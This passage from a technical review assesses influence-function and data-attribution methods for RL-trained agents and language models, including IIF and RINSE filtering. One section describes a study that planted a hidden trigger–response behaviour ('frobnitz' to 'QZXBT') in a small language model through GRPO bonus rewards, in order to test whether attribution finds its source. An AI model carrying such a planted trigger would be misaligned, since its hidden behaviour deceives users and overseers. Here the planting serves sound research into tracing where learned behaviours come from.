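Earlier researchers took low correlations with leave-one-out retraining as evidence that influence functions don't work for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that a low correlation is to be expected when training is very noisy, because one example barely shifts the distribution and it takes many runs to see the shift. The argument is sound, but it could also be used to excuse a bad method. A report of a low correlation should therefore include the noise ceiling, so that readers can tell a bad method from a good one. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that initialization and batch composition change even the scores obtained by retraining, and it recommends considering this variance before trusting an estimate.

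### When the formula assumes the wrong optimizer

Some errors come from the estimator itself, so adding reruns to a test doesn't remove them. Deng and colleagues sort these errors into mismatches between the formula and the actual training procedure, approximations within the formula, and numerical error. The largest mismatch in their experiments was that the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while training used AdamW.

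A formula derived for plain gradient descent can give wrong scores when the policy is trained with Adam. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. At the first step it has no history, so this ratio is +1 or −1 for each parameter, whatever the gradient's size. If three records have gradients of 1 each, removing one leaves the step unchanged, but the formula credits each record with a third of it. A record also affects the updates from later minibatches through Adam's running averages. Its gradient carries over as momentum, and a large gradient also shrinks those later steps by raising the average squared gradient.

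Deng and colleagues' formula for AdamW follows the effect of a removal through the parameters and both running averages. On a small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.0001, it raised the correlation between the scores and the effects of actual removals from 0.12 to 0.51. With a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation rose only from 0.02 to 0.09. At high learning rates, most of the error came from treating the effect of a removal as linear, and matching the formula to the optimizer does not fix that.

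When only a few training steps remained, however, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. This is encouraging for scores that cover a single round, although a PPO round can contain hundreds of steps. In a data selection test, the best number of steps to look ahead rose from 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 to 25 at 0.0001, so a suitable window depends on the learning rate.

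Deng and colleagues also estimate the size of each example's error from the original run. They sum a term over the remaining steps that grows with the learning rate and with the square of the predicted displacement. On two small classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. In reinforcement learning, researchers could use such an estimate to decide which scores to distrust before doing any reruns, but Deng and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over.

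### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Retraining takes too much compute for most language models, so another approach is to plant a behaviour and see whether attribution finds its source. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, did this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and released the tools as BehaviorTrace. The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT".

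Training began with 200 supervised steps on ten examples of the pairing, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO with 16 responses per step. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses received a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. The responses that received the bonus, about 9% of the 16,000 in a run, are the known cause that attribution should find. After training with three different seeds, the models used the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

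To check the cause, Nautiyal retrained without the boosted responses. This lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while removing an equal number of other responses did not change it on any seed. These runs used a closely matched earlier setup, in which the bonus continued throughout training, and they predate Nautiyal's checks for incomplete or resumed training. The share was measured on 20 prompts, so it moves in steps of 0.05. On the first seed it fell from about 1.00 to only about 0.65, because the supervised examples had already taught much of the behaviour.

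The boosted responses as a group probably reinforced the behaviour, given the agreement across seeds. But the attribution test counts each of them as a correct answer, and the agreement does not show that each one reinforced the behaviour.

### Gradient size as a rival explanation

The first test ranks all the responses in a run and takes as many from the top as there were boosted responses. Precision is the share of these that received the bonus. The targeted methods compare training gradients with the gradient for producing QZXBT. One uses the cosine of the angle between them, another is a version of TracIn, and a third is a simplified version of TRAK, which rescales compressed gradients before comparing them. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the responses by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour.

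| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Expected from random choice within the early window | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| Best possible with one gradient per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

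Every targeted method has more than four times the precision expected by chance, but gradient size alone does as well or better on two of the three seeds. Picking responses at random from the first 200 steps would beat all of them. The methods mostly identified when the bonus was active, which can be read from the step number.

Nautiyal attributes the success of gradient size to how GRPO computes advantages. Only groups with unequal rewards contribute a gradient, and normalization makes their updates similar in scale. The bonus created differences in reward, so it also created larger gradients.

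The direction of the gradient may also have added so little because most early responses contained the rewarded word. Only half were eligible for the bonus, but 43% to 47% of all early responses received it, so most must already have contained the word. Suppose all four responses in a group contain it, two get the bonus, and their other rewards are equal. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1. The two responses with the bonus make the word more likely and the other two make it less likely, so their effects on the word largely cancel. The remaining gradient can still be large because the responses differ in other ways.

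The best possible score on this test was also not far above chance, because Nautiyal stored only one gradient per step. All 16 responses in a step therefore received the same score, and no method could separate the boosted ones from the others. In the early window on the first seed, chance precision was 0.472 and the best possible was 0.582. Every method, including the random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of chance there. Step gradients therefore can't identify individual responses, but the test didn't measure whether a separate gradient for each response could.

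Nautiyal's comparison includes a baseline meant to stand for the local method of Hu and colleagues. The baseline scored exactly zero on every seed because it selected only late responses and the bonus was active only early. This result is not evidence against their method, because Hu and colleagues claim that their scores identify which records help or harm in the round that collected them. Testing this would require scoring the responses within each early step and measuring how that step's update changes without them.

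### Fluent text and changing verdicts

A second test computes a separate gradient for each response. Because the training logs did not store the text of the responses, Nautiyal generated new groups of responses with the policy saved at step 100. The test measures the probability that a method ranks a response containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is chance. The model was not trained on any of these new responses, so the test can show whether the scores identify the behaviour, but not whether they identify the responses that taught it.

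Fluency, the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of its own response, was another rival explanation. By step 100, the model produced the word in 82% to 93% of responses, so a response without it was unusual and tended to have a low probability. Ranking by fluency alone scored 0.724 in the main draw of responses for seed 2, while gradient size scored 0.721 and the best direction-based method scored 0.669. On all three saved policies, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method computed on the same responses.

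Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict within a group. The new target was the difference between the gradients of two sentences that were identical except for the word. The table shows the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
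| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

A researcher who ran only seed 0 would conclude that size is informative and direction is not, but seed 1 supports the opposite conclusion. Before the test, Nautiyal required direction to beat both chance and size with a sufficiently narrow interval, and no seed met this standard.

The result also changed within one model. A new set of responses from the seed 1 policy lowered the direction score from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from chance. Nautiyal concludes that confidence intervals from a single set of responses understate the uncertainty. These two scores are weak evidence for that, because they differ by only about 1.8 standard errors if both are equally precise, and two noisy estimates can easily fall on either side of a threshold. The differences between seeds are harder to explain this way. For gradient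 size, seeds 0 and 1 differ by about 3.5 standard errors, so the result does seem to depend on the trained policy or the particular set of responses. The experiment has too few sets per policy to separate these two explanations.

Nautiyal found one result that held on every seed. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone was closer to a target built from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses (cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30) than to one built from the word placed artificially at the start of a reply (−0.03, 0.00 and −0.11). The few tokens that carry the behaviour contribute only a small part of a whole response's gradient, so scoring tokens may work better than scoring responses. So far, the result shows only that gradients for the same word agree in similar contexts. Nautiyal did not test whether token scores find the boosted responses. The model also uses the same stored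 vector to read and write a token, which may make such agreement easier to find.

BehaviorTrace is a single-author study of one small model and one training method. Its planted behaviour is also unusually easy to spot, since searching for the word and checking the advantage would find nearly all the boosted responses without any gradients. Attribution would be most useful for behaviours that have no such marker. The results therefore don't establish that gradient attribution fails in general, but they show that a score several times better than chance can come from gradient size or fluent text. Most tests of the methods described so far lack controls for these. Liu and colleagues' group-removal test, for example, includes random scores but no ranking by gradient size.

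### A checklist for validating scores

After choosing the target, the attribution window and how to treat later data, a researcher can run the following checks, starting with those that need the least compute.

1. Check that the stored gradients include the parameters that matter. An early version of Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which left out the planted word entirely. Compressing the whole gradient solved this.
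2. Build the target from places where the behaviour occurs in the policy's own output. For a robot, this means states that the policy actually visits.
3. Calculate the result expected by chance and the best result the data allow before choosing a pass mark. If the two are close, change the test.
4. Compare the scores with a random ranking, gradient size alone, the advantage alone and the training step. A method that can't beat these has not shown that its gradient comparison adds anything.
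5. For language models, add fluency as a baseline. Then compare responses to the same prompt that are about equally fluent.
6. Remove single records from one round, repeat its updates on the same minibatches with the same optimizer, and compare the changes with the scores.
7. For longer windows, remove groups with high scores and random groups of the same size, and let the agent collect new data. Use a few pilot runs to estimate $s$, then calculate how many reruns the test needs.
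8. Repeat the test with several training seeds and, for each trained policy, several fresh sets of rollouts. Report every result, because an average over three seeds can hide a method that works on two and fails on the third.

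## Using scores to explain what the agent learned from

To explain a training round, a researcher sorts its buffer by influence score and reads the highest- and lowest-scoring records. Hu and colleagues call the most helpful ones top records and the most harmful ones bottom records.

Reading all 2,048 records in a buffer is impractical, so it helps to group them. Hu and colleagues did this for FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. They took the 100 lowest-scoring records of a round, merged those with the same square and move, and drew each group as an arrow coloured by the sign of its advantage. A reader also needs to know how common a pattern is in the whole buffer. A feature shared by 40% of the lowest-scoring records means little if 38% of all records have it.

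### Harmful records and wrong advantages

In the FrozenLake pictures for rounds 2, 5 and 10, the bottom records are mostly moves away from the goal with positive advantages and moves towards it with negative ones. Hu and colleagues show similar examples from round 5 of MiniGrid, an empty room in which the agent sees only a small area around it. In these examples, the agent moves away from the goal but still receives positive advantages.

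To measure how wrong the advantages were, Hu and colleagues compared each recorded advantage $\hat A$ with a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the returns that actually followed:

$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar V(s)$$

Here $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the average discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar V(s)$ is the average return from $s$ whichever action the agent took. This comparison covers only FrozenLake, so the MiniGrid examples are illustrations. In a significant proportion of the bottom records, $\hat A$ and $\bar A$ had opposite signs, and the gap between them was large.

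The product $\bar A \cdot \hat A$ combines both features. It is positive when the two estimates have the same sign and strongly negative when they are large and have opposite signs. The product falls as records rank lower, so helpful records tend to have advantages that match the Monte Carlo estimate in sign, and harmful records tend to have advantages of the opposite sign. The paper's main text reports a strongly negative correlation between influence and the product, which would mean the reverse. But the caption describes the product plotted against rank, with the most helpful record first, so the negative correlation is with rank and the correlation with influence is positive.

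Part of this relation follows from the formula for the score. In the one-move problem on the ice, each record's score is exactly a quarter of its recorded advantage times its true advantage. Something similar holds for a policy that has separate parameters for every state and picks each of its $k$ actions equally often. If the advantages in each state average zero, the score at the start of the round is

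$$I_i = \frac{d(s)}{k}\,\hat A_i \cdot \mathrm{mean}(\hat A \mid s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of the buffer's records that come from state $s$. The last factor is the average recorded advantage of the same move in the same state. In the appendix that gives the details, Hu and colleagues compute $\bar A$ from the buffer too, so the two quantities should be close. FrozenLake has at most 64 combinations of square and move, which gives an average of at least 32 records for each, enough for a fairly accurate average. The strong correlation is therefore what one would expect there. It is less informative about environments in which the agent rarely visits the same state twice.

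### How a credit error becomes a harmful record

Hu and colleagues switched off the slippery ice in FrozenLake, so every move goes in the direction the agent chooses. A wrong advantage must then come from the agent's later moves or from errors in the value network.

A row of five squares shows how this happens. From left to right, the squares are a hole, L, M, R and the goal. The agent moves left or right with equal probability and gets a reward of 1 at the goal, with no discounting. The true values of L, M and R are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so moving left from M has a true advantage of −0.25.

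Suppose the agent moves left from M, comes back, and then walks right to the goal. With an exact value network, the $\delta$ terms of the four moves are −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and +0.25. Hu and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives the first move a recorded advantage of

$$-0.25 + 0.25\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3) \approx +0.43$$

The record is harmful because of a failure in temporal credit assignment. The bad move gets credit for the three good moves that followed it, so training on its record makes the agent more likely to move left from M.

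If the value network is exact, a smaller $\lambda$ would fix this record's advantage. The sign is correct when $\lambda$ is below about 0.54, and the advantage is exactly −0.25 at $\lambda = 0$. But if the network predicted 0.6 for L and 0.4 for M, the advantage at $\lambda = 0$ would be +0.2, which has the wrong sign because of the prediction errors. The influence score alone does not show which of the two errors occurred, so a researcher has to look at the rollout's $\delta$ terms and check the value predictions.

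Some records are harmful even though their advantage estimates are accurate, so better estimates would not prevent the harm. For example, moving right may be correct on one square but lead into a hole from the next. Because both squares share a network, training on a record of moving right from the first square can raise the probability of moving right on both.

### Would better advantage estimates do the same job?

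If wrong advantages cause most of the harm, detecting them directly might be simpler. Hu and colleagues tried two filters that use no influence scores. Both consider only records where $\hat A$ and $\bar A$ have opposite signs. One discards those with the largest gap $|\bar A - \hat A|$, and the other discards those with the most negative product $\hat A \bar A$. For example, the first filter would discard a record with $\hat A = +1.2$ and $\bar A = -0.1$ (gap 1.3, product −0.12) before one with $\hat A = +0.5$ and $\bar A = -0.5$ (gap 1.0, product −0.25). The second filter would discard them in the opposite order.

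In FrozenLake, both filters performed about as well as filtering by influence and much better than standard PPO, averaged over three seeds. This supports the diagnosis, because removing records only for having wrong advantages gave nearly the whole benefit. It also means that influence scores added little there.

In MiniGrid, both filters did worse than standard PPO. Hu and colleagues suggest that $\bar A$ was too noisy there, or that influence scores capture other kinds of harm, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The noise would certainly be large, because a buffer holds few records for each combination of state and action. The room has 36 squares, and the agent can face four directions and take seven actions, which makes about 1,000 combinations with about two records each. If the agent visits a state once, $\bar Q$ and $\bar V$ are equal and $\bar A$ is zero. If it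 visits twice and succeeds once by luck, $\bar A$ reflects that luck, and the filter may discard a record whose original advantage was right.

More rollouts from each state would reduce the noise, but this requires resetting the environment to that state many times, which Hu and colleagues consider generally infeasible. Resetting is easier with a language model because generation can restart from any partial response, though generating the extra text still takes compute.

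Hu and colleagues compared ways of dropping or reweighting records, so their results also leave open whether influence scores work better than the simpler remedy of correcting the advantages. A researcher who has a good estimate of the true advantage can correct a misleading record instead of discarding it. In the row of squares, replacing +0.43 with −0.25 would turn the misleading record into one that teaches the agent not to move left.

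They also tested a heuristic based on the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the $\delta$ term of a single step. The heuristic comes from prioritized experience replay, which trains off-policy agents more often on surprising experiences. It ranks records by the size of their TD error and samples each with probability proportional to $(1/\text{rank})^{0.6}$, so PPO trains on the first record about 16 times as often as on the hundredth. The heuristic nearly matched influence filtering in FrozenLake, but in LunarLander the agent learned more slowly than with standard PPO and its results varied more between runs.

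One weakness of the heuristic is that a record can be surprising, and so have a large TD error, whether or not its advantage is right. In the row of squares, all four moves have TD errors of the same size, so the heuristic would give the misleading first move as much weight as each of the three good ones. Hu and colleagues add that the noise in TD errors is worse in PPO's small, fresh buffers than in a large replay buffer.

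### How one behaviour forms

Hu and colleagues also used the scores to follow a single behaviour through training. The example is again slowing down close behind another car in the driving simulator, Highway. In each round they looked at the records that most raised that action's probability, and they describe three stages.

1. At first, the top records are those in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one. The traffic situation hardly matters.
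2. Later, the top records still have this pattern, but they come from states that resemble the target state, with the agent's car close behind another.
3. As training converges, most scores are close to zero and noise determines which records come out on top.

To detect the second stage, they built a graph for each round from the records with positive scores. They connected each record to its nearest neighbours, with a weight $w_{ij}$ that is higher the more similar two records are, and computed the graph's roughness:

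$$\text{Roughness} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} w_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2$$

Here $u_i$ is a record's score divided by the largest score in the round, and $W$ is the sum of the weights over all pairs. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores. For example, a round might have two records from tailing states and two from an open road, with weights of 0.9 between records from the same situation and 0.1 between records from different ones. If each situation has one record that scores 1.0 and one that scores 0.2, the roughness is 0.58. If the tailing records score 1.0 and 0.9 and the open-road records score 0.2 and 0.1, the roughness is 0.13. In Highway, roughness was high in the first stage, dropped sharply in the second and stayed low with small fluctuations in the third.

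The first stage is close to what the score formula implies for an untrained network. In the network's last layer, a record's score is the product of two factors. The first compares the network's representations of the record's state and the target state, and the second depends on the action and the advantage. With five equally likely actions, the second factor is +0.8 for slowing down with an advantage of +1, and +0.2 for any other action with an advantage of −1. If the network does not yet distinguish between traffic situations, the first factor is similar for every record, so only the action and advantage affect the ranking. The second stage is more informative because it suggests that the network has learned to treat tailing states as a group.

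Falling roughness alone can't establish the clustering account, because roughness also falls when all records have the same score, or when one record scores so high that all the others are close to zero after scaling. The similarity measure comes from the network at the end of training, so roughness may also fall partly because the current network is becoming more like the final one. Hu and colleagues' inspection of the top records makes the clustering account more convincing than the curve alone would.

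The agent may still need experience of tailing other cars in the third stage. The gradient of an action's log-probability shrinks as the action becomes certain. At the network's outputs, it is fifty times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.50. All scores shrink with it, including those of records that keep the behaviour in place.

The evidence for the three stages comes from one behaviour in Highway and one in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm. Hu and colleagues selected behaviours whose probability rose steadily, so the pattern may not hold for behaviours that the agent learns, loses and relearns.

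### What such an explanation supports

A high score in the Highway study supports a claim about only one update, so it does not show that the agent needed the record to learn to slow down.

Suppose one round raises the probability of slowing down from 0.30 to 0.50, and the top 20 records account for a tenth of the change in log-odds. Without them, the probability would still reach about 0.48 if the other records contributed as before. The next buffer would probably contain more records of cars driving too close, which could make up the difference. The top records are then good examples of what the agent learned from, even though none of them was necessary.

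Even a claim about one update holds only for the chosen target and requires controls for gradient size and similar confounds. Local scores also tend to overrate the long-term value of late-episode records, so a list of top records is a poor summary of what mattered over a whole run.

### Leaving out whole groups of trajectories

To show that a behaviour depends on certain experiences, researchers have to train an agent without those experiences. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, but for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Replay and recollection give the same result in that setting because the agent never collects its own data.

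A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, says trajectories are preferred because an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences. Deshmukh and colleagues used a neural network to turn each trajectory into a vector, then clustered the vectors. Some clusters matched recognizable behaviors, such as falling into lava or refilling a submarine's oxygen. For each cluster, they trained a new agent on all the other data, with the same settings and initial weights.

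To explain a decision, they check which action each new agent would take in the same state. They keep the clusters whose removal changes the action most. If several tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the dataset least, measured by the distance between vectors that summarize the full and reduced datasets. The table lists the results for Seaquest, a submarine game, in order of that distance.

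| Cluster left out | Estimated value of the starting state | Decisions that changed | Distance from the full dataset | Decisions attributed to the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 5% |
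| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |

Leaving out any one cluster changed at least 90% of the decisions. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents choosing at random would differ in about 94% of cases. The retrained agents agreed with the original hardly more often than chance. Without a control that leaves out a random set of trajectories of the same size, this looks more like unstable training than the effect of particular behaviours. The share of decisions attributed to a cluster also follows the distance column closely, which suggests that the tie-break determines many of the attributions.

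A cluster that often "explains" the agent's actions is also not necessarily one that made the agent good at the game. In Seaquest, leaving out cluster 5 or 7 slightly raised the agent's estimated value, although Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's value matched or exceeded that of every retrained agent. Those two clusters account for 57% of the attributed decisions. Leaving out cluster 3 cut the estimated value from 86.0 to 3.0, yet the method attributes only 3% of decisions to it.

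Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew a grid-world task which trajectory best explained the agent's move. In 70% of cases, they chose one that the method had selected. In a second task, nine of the ten accepted one of the method's trajectories as relevant, but they rated another about as relevant as a random one. These results measure whether explanations look plausible to people, not whether the trajectories caused the decision. Deshmukh and colleagues treat the disagreements as people misjudging what had influenced the agent.

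Two groups have since tried to reproduce the work. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, rebuilt the Seaquest and walking-robot experiments, for which no code was available, and concluded that the method is effective. Their larger human study suggested that people find the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments. The other reproducibility study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), describes attributing each decision to only one cluster as a key limitation. If the agent can learn to surface for oxygen from either of two clusters, removing one may not change the behaviour, and the method would miss both.

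A long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) therefore attribute decisions to shorter behavioural segments rather than whole trajectories. Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut their Seaquest and robot trajectories into pieces of 25 to 30 steps, partly for this reason.

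Deshmukh and colleagues hope to extend their method to agents that collect their own data, but leaving out a cluster is harder to define for these agents. If a researcher removes every fall into the lava from round 3, the agent may not learn to avoid lava and may fall in again in round 4, producing new records of the same kind. The researcher could keep removing such records every round to see what happens to an agent that never learns from falling, or remove only the first set to see whether those particular falls mattered.

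## Removing harmful experiences during training

If some records make the policy worse, discarding them before the update should improve it. Hu and colleagues test this with iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), which filters one buffer at a time, and Liu and colleagues with RINSE, which filters several rounds together. Both methods usually reach a given return with less experience than standard PPO. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from scoring the records accurately.

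### Filtering one buffer at a time

IIF adds scoring and filtering to each round of PPO:

1. The current policy collects a buffer.
2. IIF scores every record at the round's starting parameters, using the same buffer as the reference.
3. It discards the lowest-scoring share $p$ of the records with negative scores.
4. PPO makes its usual passes over the remaining records.
5. The updated policy collects the next buffer.

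Hu and colleagues define $p$ as a share of the records with negative scores, not of the whole buffer. If 800 of 2,048 scores are negative, $p = 12.5\%$ removes 100 records, about 5% of the buffer, and $p = 100\%$ removes all 800.

In Hu and colleagues' single-round tests, removing the negative records usually raised the return, while removing a similar number of randomly chosen records usually lowered it, across four environments with three seeds each. The scores therefore help identify which records to drop. But every test started from an unfiltered policy, so the experiment could not show whether the gains build up when each filtered policy collects the next buffer.

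In the full runs, the main measure is the percentage of rounds IIF saves in reaching a given return. If standard PPO first reaches that return in round 30 and IIF in round 18, the saving is 40%. Across six control tasks, with three seeds each, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard PPO, and its final return was higher on almost every task. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so training on less data does not explain the improvement.

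These figures use the best $p$ for each task: 50% for FrozenLake, Acrobot and Highway, 12.5% for MiniGrid and LunarLander, and 6.25% for BipedalWalker. They are probably optimistic for a new task, where the best value would not be known in advance. The table gives the average percentage saving in rounds for several values of $p$, with the paper's error estimates.

| Share of negative records removed | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
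|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5 ± 3.1 | 29.2 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 5.1 | 28.2 ± 1.3 |
| 25% | 30.5 ± 3.3 | 35.1 ± 0.6 | 60.3 ± 10.6 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| 50% | 33.7 ± 3.4 | 36.7 ± 6.5 | 67.0 ± 5.3 | 10.2 ± 6.5 |
| 100% | 32.7 ± 1.7 | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 75.4 ± 3.6 | 8.9 ± 2.0 |

Every value in the table is positive, so filtering gives a saving at every $p$ tested, but the size of the saving can depend heavily on $p$. On LunarLander, removing all the negative records loses two thirds of the saving. On MiniGrid, removing all of them gives the largest average saving, although removing 12.5% gives the largest saving at the peak return of standard PPO. Hu and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need gentler filtering, but the MiniGrid results support this only in part.

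IIF also saves computing time. It matched standard PPO's peak in 29% less time on BipedalWalker and 72% less on MiniGrid, with the other tasks in between. (The paper's text gives 67% as the upper end, but its table has 72%.) It saves time mostly by needing fewer rounds. Over the same number of rounds, IIF was 2% to 12% faster, because the filter usually removes only a small part of the buffer.

### Detoxifying a language model with IIF

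The saving per round is much larger for a language model, where optimization takes up nearly all of the round. Hu and colleagues' toxicity experiment used the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo. One classifier supplied the reward, and another judged the model's continuations of 400 toxic Wikipedia comments in the test. IIF removed every response with a negative score, about half of each batch, which cut the time per round from 88 seconds to 45.

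IIF matched standard PPO's performance in 33% of the rounds and 17% of the time that the full standard run took. It then reached a higher reward, at 49% of the rounds and 25% of the time. The paper's fourfold speedup refers to this second comparison.

### Filtering a whole window

RINSE waits until the end of an attribution window before deciding what to remove:

1. Save the policy at the start of the window.
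2. Train normally for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if the return falls.
3. Score every record in the window, using RL-IF without the sampling term.
4. Discard a share $\rho$ of the records with negative scores, starting with the lowest.
5. Go back to the saved policy and retrain on the remaining records, one buffer after another.
6. Start the next window with the retrained policy.

The retraining in step 5 is off-policy, because the original policy collected the buffers. The objective for round $t$ is

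$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(a\mid s)}\,\hat A - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta'_t}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters that collected the buffer and $\theta'_t$ are those of the retrained policy at the start of the round. The ratio corrects for differences in how often the two policies choose an action, but not for differences in how often they reach a state. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves within the round. Normal training in steps 1 and 2 also has a KL penalty, but there the collecting policy and the policy at the start of the round are the same. During retraining, the penalty no longer ties the policy to the one that collected the data, so the two can drift further apart with each round of the window.

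Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with standard PPO and IIF on six control tasks, again with three seeds. They measured the data and time each method needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of standard PPO's peak return, then averaged over the three levels. The table gives the results, with standard errors, as percentages of what standard PPO needed, so lower is better.

| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
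|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3 ± 3.3 | 74.9 ± 3.7 | 110.2 ± 3.7 | 103.0 ± 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 57.7 ± 8.5 | 45.4 ± 7.3 | 75.0 ± 11.0 | 63.9 ± 10.4 |
| LunarLander | 52.6 ± 6.0 | 49.8 ± 3.7 | 76.1 ± 8.5 | 89.9 ± 6.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 74.8 ± 5.0 | 47.1 ± 9.7 | 94.9 ± 6.0 | 67.9 ± 13.6 |
| Hopper | 72.2 ± 14.6 | 63.9 ± 11.9 | 94.5 ± 18.8 | 88.9 ± 16.7 |
| FrozenLake | 64.2 ± 12.2 | 53.5 ± 5.0 | 133.4 ± 26.0 | 116.3 ± 12.5 |

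RINSE needed less data than IIF on all six tasks, although the difference exceeds two standard errors only on Ant and BipedalWalker. Liu and colleagues report an average reduction of 42.8% from standard PPO, but the six values in their table average 44%.

RINSE also had the highest peak return on every task. On Ant it reached 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for standard PPO. On BipedalWalker the peaks were 146, 111 and 48. The lead over IIF is uncertain even on Ant, where RINSE's standard error is 409. On LunarLander the two filters were nearly tied, at 195.3 and 195.0, and both clearly beat standard PPO, which peaked at 99.

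### The cost of the extra pass

Using less data did not always save time. RINSE was slower than standard PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, and slower than IIF on LunarLander. Each round requires scoring and a second training pass, which together added 62% to 128% to the ordinary time for a round.

These overheads are hard to reconcile with the reported times. On Ant, a round of RINSE takes 2.12 times as long as an ordinary round, and RINSE needs 74.9% as many rounds. Multiplying the two gives 159% of standard PPO's time, not the reported 103%. The same calculation for the other tasks gives the following.

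| Task | Extra cost per round | Time implied by the per-round cost | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 112% | 159% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 107% | 94% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 120% | 109% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 62% | 76% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 110% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 128% | 122% | 116% |

Averaging over seeds and return levels could explain small gaps, but probably not the one on Ant. Judging by the time per round, RINSE would be slower than standard PPO on four of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

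The time comparison with IIF is also uncertain. Dividing IIF's time by its data use suggests that each of its rounds took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as a round of standard PPO, but Hu and colleagues found IIF rounds slightly faster than standard ones. Liu and colleagues may have used a slower implementation, in which case IIF's speed advantage is larger than their table shows.

RINSE's data savings depend on whether the rollouts used only for scoring are counted. To score a window, RINSE needs rollouts from the policy at the end of that window. It never trains on them, because the retrained policy collects new ones. A window of five rounds therefore requires six buffers. Liu and colleagues describe their measure as the amount of training data and don't say whether it includes the sixth buffer. If it doesn't, counting that buffer raises RINSE's average data use from 56% to 67% of standard PPO's,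 almost the same as IIF's 68%. Shorter windows would raise it further, since every window needs one extra buffer. IIF needs no extra buffer because it scores each buffer against itself.

### The toxicity result for RINSE

Liu and colleagues also tested RINSE on reducing toxicity in GPT-Neo, with windows of two rounds and 64 responses per round. RINSE reached standard PPO's lowest test toxicity in less than a third of the time PPO took and less than half the time IIF took. Each RINSE round took about 1.5 times as long as a standard PPO round, so RINSE must have needed only about a fifth as many rounds as PPO.

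A model can become less toxic by producing dull or broken text, so they also compared text quality at equal toxicity. RINSE's continuations were somewhat more predictable under a separate language model, which suggests they were more fluent (median perplexity 43.4 ± 2.6, against 50.5 ± 5.3 for standard PPO). They were also more varied, with 79% distinct word pairs against 72%.

RINSE outperformed IIF when both filters removed 10% of the negative responses, but this doesn't show that RINSE beats IIF with the settings that had worked best for IIF. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, IIF removed all the negative responses. Much of its speedup there came from halving the batch, and removing only about 5% of the responses loses nearly all of that saving.

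### Why removing every negative record can backfire

The effect of removing one record depends on which others remain, so influences are not additive, and removing every harmful record may not be the best choice.

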